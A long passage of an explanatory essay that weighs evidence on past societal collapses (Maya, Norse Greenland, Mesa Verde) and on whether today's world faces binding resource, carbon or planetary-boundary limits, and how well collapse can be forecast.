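Between about 760 and 910, one royal court after another in the southern Maya lowlands, in what is now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, stopped carving dated monuments. Most of the region's several million people were gone within a few centuries. Drought has firmer support as a cause than a shortage of land or soil. A stalagmite from a cave in Yucatán records eight wet-season droughts of at least three years between 871 and 1021, one of which lasted 13 years. A shortage of land or soil is plausible because the population was large and had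 cleared much of the forest, but lake mud shows that the worst erosion in parts of the region came many centuries before the population peaked.

Drought doesn't explain the whole decline either. War had emptied some southern cities by the 760s, before those droughts, and Chichén Itzá flourished in the drier north while the south declined. Trade was also moving to the coasts. Crowding and small reserves probably made each of these shocks worse, but nobody has shown that the region would have failed without them. Maya kingdoms survived elsewhere until the Spanish took the last one in 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

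Diamond also cited the Norse, who settled Greenland around 985 and disappeared from it in the 15th century. He argued that they damaged their pastures and clung to European habits, refusing even to eat fish. But their bones suggest that they did adapt, since seafood, much of it probably seal, rose from about a fifth of their diet to as much as four fifths. The colony had perhaps 2,500 people at its height and paid for its imports largely with walrus ivory, which lost value when elephant ivory became plentiful in Europe. The Black Death struck Norway, its main trading partner, in 1349, and the climate became colder and drier. The colony could have ended without a great die-off, since a net loss of ten people a year, through emigration or slightly fewer births, would empty a colony of 2,500 in 250 years.

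### Which kind of collapse

| Case | Local population | Government or way of life | Best-supported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easter Island before 1722 | No large fall | Statue-raising probably ended | Unclear, perhaps drought |
| Easter Island, 1860s | Fell to about 110 | Broke down | Slave raids and smallpox |
| Mesa Verde, 1275–85 | Fell to zero, mostly by migration | Villages ended, people rebuilt elsewhere | Drought in a full landscape |
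| Southern Maya lowlands | Fell steeply | Royal courts ended | Drought, war, crowding |
| Norse Greenland | Fell to zero | Ended | Lost trade, climate, emigration |

Tainter, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of "an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By this definition the Maya courts certainly collapsed, whatever happened to their subjects. The Resilience article counts a drastic fall in population "and/or complexity" as collapse, so either is enough. But the overshoot argument is that a population outgrows its food supply and then shrinks through hunger. An abandoned palace or an empty valley is not enough to show that this happened.

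The cause of a population decline can't be determined from the decline alone. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* describes forest growing back over Neolithic farmland in several parts of northern Europe, and compares it with the regrowth that followed the Justinian plague and the Black Death.

None of these societies is a clear case of people ruining their environment and then starving. Mesa Verde comes closest to overshoot, and the Maya lowlands may be another partial case, since crowding in both places left people with little protection against drought. Diamond's examples are not a random sample of past societies, so they cannot show how often societies overshoot. Most of Mesa Verde's farmers survived by moving away, which the world's population as a whole cannot do. Easter Island seemed the best analogy for the modern world because its people could not leave either, but the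 evidence now suggests that the island lost its forest without losing most of its people.

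## Which limits bind today

Past societies give the overshoot argument little support, so the case that the modern world has overshot has to rest on current measurements. That case has changed since 1972. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, argued that innovation freed the world from the resource limit but brought it up against the pollution limit. Companies learned to extract more dispersed fossil fuels, so the world kept burning them for longer. (Herrington, writing as Branderhorst, also found BAU2 among the best fits to the data.)

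A limit binds if it stops growth before any other limit does. In *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, the physicist Gazeau (2026) proposed comparing reserve times to find the binding limit. A reserve time is the difference between a stock's present level and its critical level, divided by the net change per year. The calculation works for ore that miners use up and for sinks, such as the air or the sea, where waste builds up. In this section, collapse means a steep fall in output or population, as in World3.

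### Ore, fertiliser and food

Known copper reserves have tripled since 1972, to about 980 million tonnes, but mining has grown nearly as fast, to 23 million tonnes a year. The reserves would last 43 years at today's rate, against 36 in 1972. Mining companies spend little on proving ore they won't need for half a century, so the number of years a metal's reserves would last stays at a few decades and reflects how far ahead companies plan more than how much metal is in the ground.

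Prices are a better sign of scarcity, but the evidence from them is mixed. The economic historian David Jacks tracked the inflation-adjusted prices of 40 commodities from 1900 to 2015. Overall, they rose modestly after 1950. Commodities mined or pumped from the ground mostly became more expensive, while those that are grown mostly became cheaper. Booms and slumps lasting a decade or more were much larger than either trend, which is why the rerun of Simon's bet came out nearly even.

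Supplies of some minerals are tight. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected existing and planned copper mines to fall about 30% short of demand in 2035. A new mine takes about 17 years to go from discovery to production, and the average grade of copper ore has dropped by about 40% since 1991. World3's extraction table describes this kind of decline, but falling grades also reflect miners' ability to profit from ore they once left alone. Politics limits the supply of rare earths, as China refines about nine tenths of them and restricted exports in 2025.

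The war of 2026 caused a sudden oil shortage. *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (UN DESA, 2026) found that this energy shock had stopped the worldwide fall in inflation, but still projected that the world economy would grow 2.5% that year.

Phosphorus is the input that comes closest to Nordhaus's definition of an essential resource, since no crop can grow without it. Miners extract about 240 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year, and known reserves are about 74 billion tonnes, enough for 300 years at that rate, so the world is not about to run out. Two thirds of the reserves are in Morocco, which is a risk for buyers.

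Farmers have roughly tripled cereal yields per hectare since 1961, and the total area of crops and pasture has shrunk slightly since about 2000. But wild fisheries and groundwater in some farming regions have run into limits. The world's catch of wild fish has stayed near 90 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, and fish farming has supplied all the growth in fish production since then. Fleets now overfish more than a third of stocks, compared with a tenth in 1974. In north-west India, northern China and the American High Plains, farmers pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it. In both cases nobody owns the resource or charges for it, as the economists would have predicted.

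### The population loop

Births drive one of World3's two growth loops, and in the real world that loop has nearly stopped. Its strength depends on the number of children per woman divided by the number needed to replace the parents' generation. In the 1960s women had about five children, and replacement took nearly three because so many children died. Each generation was therefore about 1.7 times as large as the one before, equivalent to about 2% growth a year. According to UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. With worldwide replacement at about 2.2, each generation is only about 5% larger than the last.

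Population is still growing mostly because there are so many young adults. UN DESA attributes 79% of the growth up to 2054 to this age structure. It expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, up from 8.2 billion in 2024, and puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, compared with about 30% ten years earlier.

Other researchers expect the peak sooner. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think fertility is probably below replacement already and that population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Their best evidence is that, in recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

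World3 has no such peak in a rich, growing world. In the 1974 version, couples start from a norm of four children. Wealth cuts this by a quarter, and a level income cuts it by another 30%, which gives

4 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 2.1

children per couple. If incomes are rising by 2% a year, the figure is about 2.4. So population in the model goes on growing slowly until hunger or pollution raises the death rate. In reality more than half of all countries are already below 2.1, and most of them got there while incomes were rising. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* counts 64 countries and territories past their peak in 2026, mostly because of falling birth rates. The yearly number of deaths will rise as the world ages, but people will die later in life. UN DESA expects life expectancy to go from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

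*What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes a central scenario in which population peaks around 2080 and falls 58% to about 4.2 billion by 2300, or about 0.4% a year. That isn't dramatically slower than the half a billion people a decade that Turner read off World3's standard run, but here the cause is fewer births. The four scenarios range from about 1 billion people in 2300 to more than 15 billion, which is too wide a range to rely on any one of them.

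A smaller population helps less than one might hope, because the investment loop still drives economic growth. If income per person grows by 2% a year for the 60 years up to the UN's projected population peak, it will rise 3.3-fold, while population will rise by only a quarter. United Nations officials said when they published the projection that slower population growth does not remove the need to cut each person's environmental impact.

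### How scientists set a planetary boundary

The best-known attempt to measure the load on the world's sinks is the planetary boundaries framework, which the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009. They picked nine processes that keep the planet in roughly the state it has been in for the last 12,000 years, the period in which people took up farming. For each process they chose one or two measurable quantities and set a level they considered safe for each quantity.

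In *Planetary Health Check 2025*, Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) set each boundary by looking at how far the quantity varied over those 12,000 years, assessments by the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, simulations, and possible tipping points, where a small push sets off a large change that is hard to reverse. They place the boundary on the cautious side, so a zone of increasing risk begins beyond it, followed by a high-risk zone.

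The table uses their boundaries and 2025 values. The 2026 values come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an online companion to the latest edition.

| Quantity | Boundary | High risk from | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 426 |
| Extra heat trapped (watts per square metre) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 3.1 |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 165 |
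| Phosphorus spread on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Share of plant growth that people take | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Share of original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Ozone (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | 286 |

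Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from aragonite, a mineral that dissolves more easily as the sea gets more acidic. For aragonite, forest and ozone, lower values are worse.

Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the latest count. Only the ozone layer and fine particles in the air are still within safe limits. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists climate, living nature, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and synthetic substances as high-risk, and places land, fresh water and ocean acidity in the zone of increasing risk.

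*9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026) reports that all seven are at their worst recorded values. That doesn't fit the last two columns, in which forest cover improves by five points in a year and the share of plant growth that people take drops by nine. Forests don't regrow that fast, so the researchers have presumably revised their data or methods. The drop in the share of plant growth is nearly as large as the boundary itself and moves the world from far inside the high-risk zone to its edge.

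### What a crossed boundary means

The number of planetary boundaries crossed depends on where researchers set them. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025, when Sakschewski and colleagues raised its boundary because they had a better estimate of pre-industrial conditions. They set the boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial level of aragonite saturation, which falls as acidity rises. The sea is becoming more acidic, but under the old boundary of 2.75 it would still count as safe and the total would still be six. For synthetic chemicals the boundary is zero untested substances, so releasing any untested substance crosses it.

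In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, argued that six of the nine planetary-boundary processes, including nitrogen, fresh water and land use, have no known threshold for the planet as a whole. Too much nitrogen kills life in a bay, and the damage adds up across many bays, but nobody has found a worldwide level at which it suddenly gets worse. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar objection about biodiversity in 2018 and added that a "safe" limit could encourage people to use nature up to that limit. Rockström and others replied that boundaries were always meant to be set a cautious distance from possible tipping points, not at them.

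Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of harm, but it does not mean that collapse will follow. Sakschewski and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe the rising risk precisely. Thompson reports that Katherine Richardson, who led an earlier assessment, compared it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in 1987, and people have since come to live longer and eat more. World3 included a rough curve for the harm that pollution does, and without one nobody can predict a fall in food or output from a crossed boundary.

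In 2021 Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimated that warming had lowered the productivity of world farming by about 21% since 1961, compared with a world without warming. Productivity still rose a great deal over those years, so warming has slowed its growth without reversing it.

Carbon is the tightest limit, and at present rates it will bind long before fossil fuels run out. Burning the known reserves of coal, oil and gas would release roughly 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 80 years' worth of emissions at the present rate. For an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, people can emit only about 1,000 billion tonnes more, or about 25 years' worth. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air will reach the high-risk line of 450 parts per million in eight or nine years if it keeps rising by nearly 3 parts per million a year. Phosphate rock would last 300 years, but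 farmers already spread three times the amount of phosphorus that the framework considers safe.

Gazeau's model shows what happens when waste is the limit. Nature removes more waste as waste builds up, but only up to a maximum. In the worked example the maximum is 10 units a year, and growth stops when the stock of waste reaches 8 units, at which point nature removes

10 × 8/(5 + 8) ≈ 6.2

units a year. If each unit of activity makes one unit of waste, activity settles at 6.2. It may swing past that level on the way, even above 10, but it comes back, because the waste slows growth at once. It can stay above 10 only if people do not respond to the waste or respond late. The model is pure theory, and Gazeau has not fitted it to the Earth, but carbon dioxide looks like the case with the late response, because most of the harm comes decades after the emissions.

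The sinks may also be weakening. Land and sea have absorbed more than half of people's greenhouse gas emissions over the last 150 years, according to Sakschewski and colleagues, who see signs that forests and soils are taking up less. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that the latest edition raises the question of whether current models overestimate how well the land sink will hold up. If the land sink fails, the carrying capacity falls, as it did on St Matthew Island, though nobody knows by how much.

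### The ecological footprint

The ecological footprint puts many of these loads into one unit, and it gave rise to the popular claim that humanity uses 1.8 Earths. Mathis Wackernagel and William Rees developed it in the 1990s. For each product,

footprint = (amount consumed / average yield per hectare) × equivalence factor

where the equivalence factor converts, say, a hectare of cropland into hectares of average productivity, or global hectares. Adding up crops, pasture, timber, fishing grounds and built-up land gives one part of the total. The other part is the forest that would be needed to absorb people's carbon dioxide.

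The ecological footprint converts carbon dioxide emissions into the area of forest needed to absorb them. The sea takes up about a quarter of each tonne emitted, and the remaining 0.75 tonnes contain about 0.2 tonnes of carbon. An average hectare of forest absorbs 0.73 tonnes of carbon a year, so absorbing the rest takes 0.28 hectares. Multiplying by about 1.3, the factor that converts forest to global hectares, gives 0.36 global hectares. The average person causes about 4.7 tonnes of fossil emissions a year and so needs about 1.7 global hectares for carbon alone, more than the 1.5 or so that the planet has per person.

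Carbon therefore makes up about 60% of the footprint, and everything else comes to about 0.7 Earths. Linus Blomqvist and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the whole overshoot comes from the carbon term. They also noted that the crop term can never show overshoot. Dividing the world's harvest by the world's average yield gives the area of cropland, so the calculation misses soil damage caused by farming for larger harvests. The size of the carbon term depends on how much carbon a hectare of forest is assumed to absorb. Assuming about four times as much, as some fast-growing plantations do absorb, would eliminate the calculated overshoot without any change in the atmosphere.

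Rees and Wackernagel answered that the footprint leaves out a lot of damage and so is probably too low. They are right that it misses erosion and falling water tables, and the world does emit more carbon than its sinks absorb. But the figure of 1.8 Earths adds little to what the carbon dioxide record shows, and it encourages people to think that food and timber harvests have overshot too.

### Output, emissions and materials

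Whether growth must run into the carbon limit depends on decoupling, which means growth in output without matching growth in emissions or materials. Decoupling is relative if emissions grow more slowly than output, and absolute if emissions fall while output grows. The arithmetic is short:

growth of emissions ≈ growth of output − yearly fall in emissions per unit of output

Since 1990 the world's output has grown by a little over 3% a year, and its carbon per unit of output has fallen by not quite 2% a year. This is relative decoupling, in which emissions grow more slowly than output but still rise. Fossil emissions went from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to 38 billion in 2025. To cut emissions by 5% a year while output grows by 3%, carbon per unit of output would have to fall by 8% a year, more than four times as fast as it has since 1990.

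Some countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew. Britain has halved the emissions from its territory since 1990, while its economy grew by about 80%. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, counted 35 countries that did this between 2015 and 2024, which together produce 27% of the world's fossil emissions. Moving factories abroad explains only part of the fall in the richest countries, since emissions have also fallen in many of them when researchers include those from making imported goods.

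In 2023, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel studied eleven rich countries whose economies had grown while their carbon emissions fell, even counting emissions from imports. At their 2013–2019 pace, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. Such absolute decoupling is therefore possible, which the stricter critics of growth used to doubt, but it has been far too slow.

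Materials look worse. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted 30 billion tonnes of ore, fuel, sand and crops in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. Economic output grew about fivefold in that time, so each dollar of output now takes perhaps 30% less material, though most of that gain came before 2000. Several rich countries seem to have cut their use of materials, but much of the cut disappears when statisticians count the materials used to make their imports. Nearly half the tonnage is sand, gravel and other building minerals, which are not close to running out worldwide, so total tonnage is a poor guide to which limit is near.

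### Earth4All and the missing collapse

The Club of Rome returned to modelling in 2022 with Earth4All, a project it runs with several research institutes. Herrington notes that Jørgen Randers, who worked on the 1972 book, built the model with the same system dynamics method. Earth4All's *Activity Report* (2026) describes two scenarios that run from 1980 to 2100. In Too Little Too Late, governments continue the policies of the last forty years. Output keeps growing, inequality widens, and mistrust makes climate change harder to address. In the Giant Leap, countries make large changes on poverty, inequality, women's rights, food and energy. One target is to limit the richest 10% to at most 40% of income. In this scenario, warming stays below 2°C and population stays well below nine billion.

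The new element is a social tension index. The model calculates average wellbeing from factors including workers' incomes, public services, inequality and warming. Tension rises when wellbeing improves more slowly than people have come to expect, and higher tension makes governments slower to carry out reforms, which holds wellbeing back further. World3 left out this positive feedback loop in politics. Like Turchin's stress index, social tension can't be measured directly. Earth4All runs surveys, and in the 2026 one, about seven in ten people across 17 countries thought there was too much inequality. But an opinion survey can't confirm that tension slows reform by the amount in the equations.

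Neither scenario has the steep fall of the 1972 runs, mostly because of how Randers built the model. It has no single stock of ore that takes more and more capital to extract as it shrinks, and solar and wind power can replace fossil fuels. Technology improves every year, though inequality and warming slow it down, and women have fewer children as incomes rise. The Sussex group and the economists asked for changes close to these in the 1970s, and the changes have the effect they predicted. Warming gradually lowers yields and productivity, with no tipping points, so it is about as hard to make Earth4All produce an abrupt collapse as it was to make World3 produce endless growth.

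Earth4All still calls business as usual the greatest existential risk to humanity. That judgement may be right, but it does not come from the business-as-usual scenario, in which the economy is still growing. Earth4All argues that rising tension makes a breakdown of society more likely, but its model does not simulate that breakdown.

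## Can a collapse be seen coming?

Predictions of collapse vary in strength. The weakest is that a society is fragile, so that a shock it once survived could now bring it down. A stronger one gives the chance that it will fail within, say, ten years, and the strongest gives a date. Earth4All's modellers warn of a social breakdown without dating it, while Nebel and colleagues put the collapse between 2024 and 2030. For earthquakes, scientists can give the chance because they know how often earthquakes of each size occur, but Edmonds and Gershenson point out that scientists cannot tell from this when the next one will come.

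The best data are on states. The people who collect these data count the end of a state as a collapse, even if only the rulers change and few people die.

### How long states last

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of 41 ancient empires. They lasted 220 years on average and roughly fitted an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting more than *t* years is e^(−t/220). The chance of ending within a given decade is then

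1 − e^(−10/220) = 1 − 0.956 = 4.4%

If Arbesman is right, an empire's chance of surviving another ten years is the same at any age, so its age doesn't help predict how soon it will end. An empire that has already lasted 200 years survives another ten with probability e^(−210/220)/e^(−200/220) = e^(−10/220), the same as a new empire.

Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints his list, so anyone can check the claim by counting.

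| Age of empire | Still standing at the start | Ended during the century | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | 41 | 14 | 34% |
| 100–199 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 200–299 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 300–399 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The exponential formula gives 37% for every row, and with so few empires the differences could easily be due to chance. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis on 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their lifespans also fit an exponential curve, with an average of 298 years, which implies a 3.3% chance of ending per decade.

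Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They studied premodern states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they found this both in their own list of 324 states and in a separate database of 291.

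The two results are closer than they look because they differ mainly on young states. Arbesman's formula implies that about eight of his 41 empires should have ended within 50 years, but only one did. His data therefore also show the low early risk that Scheffer and colleagues found, but grouping the lifetimes by whole centuries hides it.

That low early risk may not be real. Arbesman's list dates each empire from its "adulthood", so an empire that broke up while still growing would probably not be on it. Short-lived kingdoms also leave fewer records, so any list could make young states look safer than they were. Ciliberti's list includes several empires that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's Palmyra, and it shows no clear sign that young empires were safer.

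The samples and definitions differ too. Luke Kemp, who worked on the 2023 analysis, objects in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that Arbesman's sample stops at 600 CE and omits some earlier empires. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately. Other samples give different patterns. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports that the risk rises with age for whole civilisations, and *Cliophysics* finds that in some African countries it starts high, falls, then rises again.

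How the risk changes with age is therefore unsettled, but the average risk is fairly consistent, at three to five per cent a decade. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that it was unclear whether this applies to modern states, because modern technology and international cooperation may make them more stable.

An empire's size gives little warning either. Ciliberti measured size by the number of modern countries an empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they ended. Those that lasted longer usually shrank in the last fifth of their lives, but they were still large at the end.

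### Slower recovery as a warning

An average can't predict what will happen to a particular society. Ecologists have proposed a test that might, based on how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. A marble in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl gets shallower, the marble takes longer to return, and eventually a nudge sends it over the edge. Ecologists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down".

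Suppose *x* is the distance from normal and a fraction *ρ* of it remains after a year:

next x = ρx + new shock

This fraction is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. If the shocks have a variance of 1, *x* has a variance of 1/(1 − ρ²). As recovery slows, both the autocorrelation and the variance rise.

| ρ | Years to recover halfway | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
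| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

A researcher can measure both without knowing what is weakening the society, which is the method's great attraction.

Downey, Haas and Shennan looked for early warning signals among Europe's first farmers in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (2016). Collapse here means a fall in population, which in some regions reached 60% in less than a century (Cosmos, *Societal collapse can be foretold if you see the early warning signs*). They estimated population from more than 13,000 radiocarbon-dated items (IFLScience, *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*). Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions.

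Downey and colleagues relied on summed radiocarbon dates, which probably produced a false decline on Easter Island. They simulated the effects of calibration and uneven sampling and found them unlikely to explain the pattern. However, every region they studied collapsed, so they could calculate a hit rate (78%) but not a false-alarm rate. Nobody knows how often the same signals appear in populations that go on to do well.

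Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, had much finer data, a yearly count of felled trees over eight centuries, taken from tree rings. Construction collapsed five times. They removed the slow trend from the counts, moved a 60-year window along each period of building (20 years for the two shortest periods), and calculated the autocorrelation and variance at each step. Both rose before four of the five collapses. They repeated the test on a thousand randomised versions of each series and estimated a 0.4% probability that such rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance.

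The exception was the last collapse, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region. Both measures moved erratically beforehand. The series may have been too short, but Scheffer and colleagues thought outside forces, including the drought, were more important this time. Mesa Verde is the closest to overshoot among well-studied past societies, so the method gave no warning in the case that matters most to the overshoot argument. Scheffer and colleagues, too, tested only periods that ended in collapse.

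One comparison includes a society that survived. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) used the sizes of more than 2,500 dwellings to compare Mesa Verde with the Zuni area to the south. Settlement sizes became more varied in both places during the 1200s. The people of Mesa Verde left, while the Zuni moved into large planned towns, and their descendants still live in the area. As a warning of abandonment, the change in settlement sizes was therefore correct for Mesa Verde but a false alarm for Zuni. The size of public buildings became more varied only at Mesa Verde, and Spielmann and colleagues suggest that Zuni's steadier institutions helped its people manage the change. With only two cases, this is still a hypothesis.

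Ecologists have enough cases to count how often warning signals give false alarms, and the results are discouraging. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues studied honey bee colonies, where mathematical models predict slowing down before a collapse. In temperature records from real hives, the signals appeared but barely separated the colonies that died from those that lived. A simple fall in average temperature separated them slightly better.

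False alarms and misses also have a theoretical explanation. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) explains that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first, and others slow down without changing abruptly afterwards. The theory works best when slow pressure pushes a system towards a threshold, and it gives no warning of an invasion or other sudden large shock.

Even if the theory applied to the modern world, it would be hard to use, because reasonably good yearly figures for world output begin only around 1950. A 60-year window fits into that record in only 17 positions, and each overlaps almost entirely with the next.

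### Turchin's forecast for 2010–2020

Turchin predicted in *Nature* in 2010 that western Europe and the United States would probably see "growing instability" over the next ten years. He based the forecast on structural-demographic theory, which traces unrest to falling relative wages, too many would-be elites and a weakening state.

Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against a database of demonstrations and riots. In the United States, both had fallen from a peak in the late 1960s and stayed low until 2010. Between 2010 and 2018, the yearly number of each rose about tenfold. Britain followed a similar pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. They finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

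Turchin's prediction was better than a lucky guess about a visible trend, because he correctly predicted a reversal. Unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and someone who extended that trend would have predicted calm.

However, the prediction was vague. Turchin set no threshold for "growing instability" and did not say how many riots he expected or how confident he was. Instability started from such a low level that almost any rise would have counted. Most of the increase was also in peaceful demonstrations, which outnumbered riots five to one in the United States after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. The theory is about revolutions and state breakdown, and peaceful demonstrations are weak evidence of either.

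Turchin had also built a quantitative model for only one country, the United States. The British model came out in 2017, when the decade was mostly over, and in 2020 Turchin and Korotayev still had none for France, Italy or Spain. Unrest rose in those countries too. This could mean that the theory applies widely, or that a shared cause, such as the financial crisis or social media, drove the unrest regardless of the pressures in each country. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that such closely connected countries are not independent cases.

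They did not compare the forecast with a rival one either. A forecaster who expected unrest to return to its post-war average would also have predicted a rise from 2010. So would someone relying on the 50-year cycle that Turchin sees in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Neither method uses data on wages or elites, so the rise does not show that the causes in the model produced it.

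Few others have tried to test structural-demographic theory. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, found 35 works mainly about the theory. One calculated the stress index for France from 1950 to 2023, but only two set out to test the theory, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment.

### Why long-range forecasts fail

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because knowing it would mean it had already been discovered. Nobody can therefore predict the part of history that depends on new knowledge.

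The dispute over limits depends on what people will invent, which Popper argued cannot be predicted. The geologists who predicted peak oil did not foresee how much oil would come from shale, and in Nordhaus's growth formula the outcome depends on *h*, the rate of technical progress. But Popper's argument does not rule out every forecast. He accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, and *The Limits to Growth* mostly offered predictions of that kind. Some quantities also change slowly enough to forecast without knowing about future inventions. The United Nations' 1958 forecast of world population in 2000 was close, partly because many of the people who would be alive then had already been born.

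Studies of expert forecasters support the same conclusion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. In later tournaments that he helped run for American intelligence agencies, some people consistently did much better, but mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

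Short-term forecasts of state failure are more promising, because there are many states to learn from. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and several colleagues published a model that used a few facts about a country, such as its type of government and infant mortality, to predict whether it would suffer a serious political crisis. Two years ahead, it classified more than 80% of cases correctly.

Even a model that is right 80% of the time gives many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 countries are heading for a crisis in a given year. The model flags 16 of them, but it also flags 196 of the 980 that are safe, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real. A list of countries at risk is still useful to someone deciding where to send diplomats or food aid, but it does not predict that any particular country will fail.

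No such sample exists for the world as a whole. Hundreds of states have ended while their neighbours carried on, and most of their people ended up under another government. The lifespan figures are therefore not direct evidence of how likely all states are to fail together.

The world's own record also provides little evidence about the risk of collapse. The industrial economy has lasted about 200 years without a worldwide collapse. If the risk had been 1.5% every year, the chance of lasting this long would have been only about 5%, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A risk much higher than that is therefore unlikely, but a risk of 1.5% a year still adds up to 78% over a century, and the record is also consistent with a risk near zero.

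Some writers estimate how long the industrial economy will last from its age alone. If the present is a random moment in the economy's life, there is a 95% chance that it falls outside the first and last 2.5% of that life. The economy would then have between 5 and 7,800 years left, a range too wide to be useful. *Theories and Models*, a review of work on predicting societal collapse, also questions whether the present can be treated as a random moment, because population and technology have changed so fast in recent decades that it looks unusual.

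Edmonds and Gershenson go further and doubt that models of complex societies should give probabilities at all, because people's interactions can produce a new kind of process that the model leaves out. They would instead use models to trace some possible outcomes, so that people can prepare for ones they would not otherwise have thought of.

### Managing a risk without a date

Engineers already plan for earthquakes without knowing the year one will strike. Many building codes require a structure to withstand shaking that has a 10% chance of occurring within 50 years. At Arbesman's average rate, an empire has about a 20% chance of ending within 50 years.

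The archaeological evidence supports preparing for shocks in general. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on both the Pueblo study and the survival analysis, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. Harvests in the Pueblo Southwest failed many times without a collapse. Grain stores, spare farmland and trusted institutions help in a drought, a war or an outbreak of disease, so a government can build them up without knowing which will come first. Oil stocks helped in this way in 2026, during a war that no depletion curve had predicted.

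This approach still needs a rough idea of the risk, because protection costs money. Suppose a collapse would halve the world's output for 50 years, a loss of 25 years' output. Reserves that cut the yearly risk by a tenth would save, on average, 2.5 years' output multiplied by that risk. If they cost 0.1% of output a year, they are worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.04% a year. A much larger programme that halved the risk but cost 5% of output a year would be worth buying only if the risk were at least 0.4% a year. These sums leave out the deaths, which would lower both thresholds, and any harm the programme itself does, as India's forced sterilisations did.

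The case for cheap reserves therefore holds across most of the risk estimates consistent with the world's historical record. Justifying a deliberate end to growth, as Meadows and colleagues proposed, would require a higher estimate of the risk or a lower estimate of the cost.
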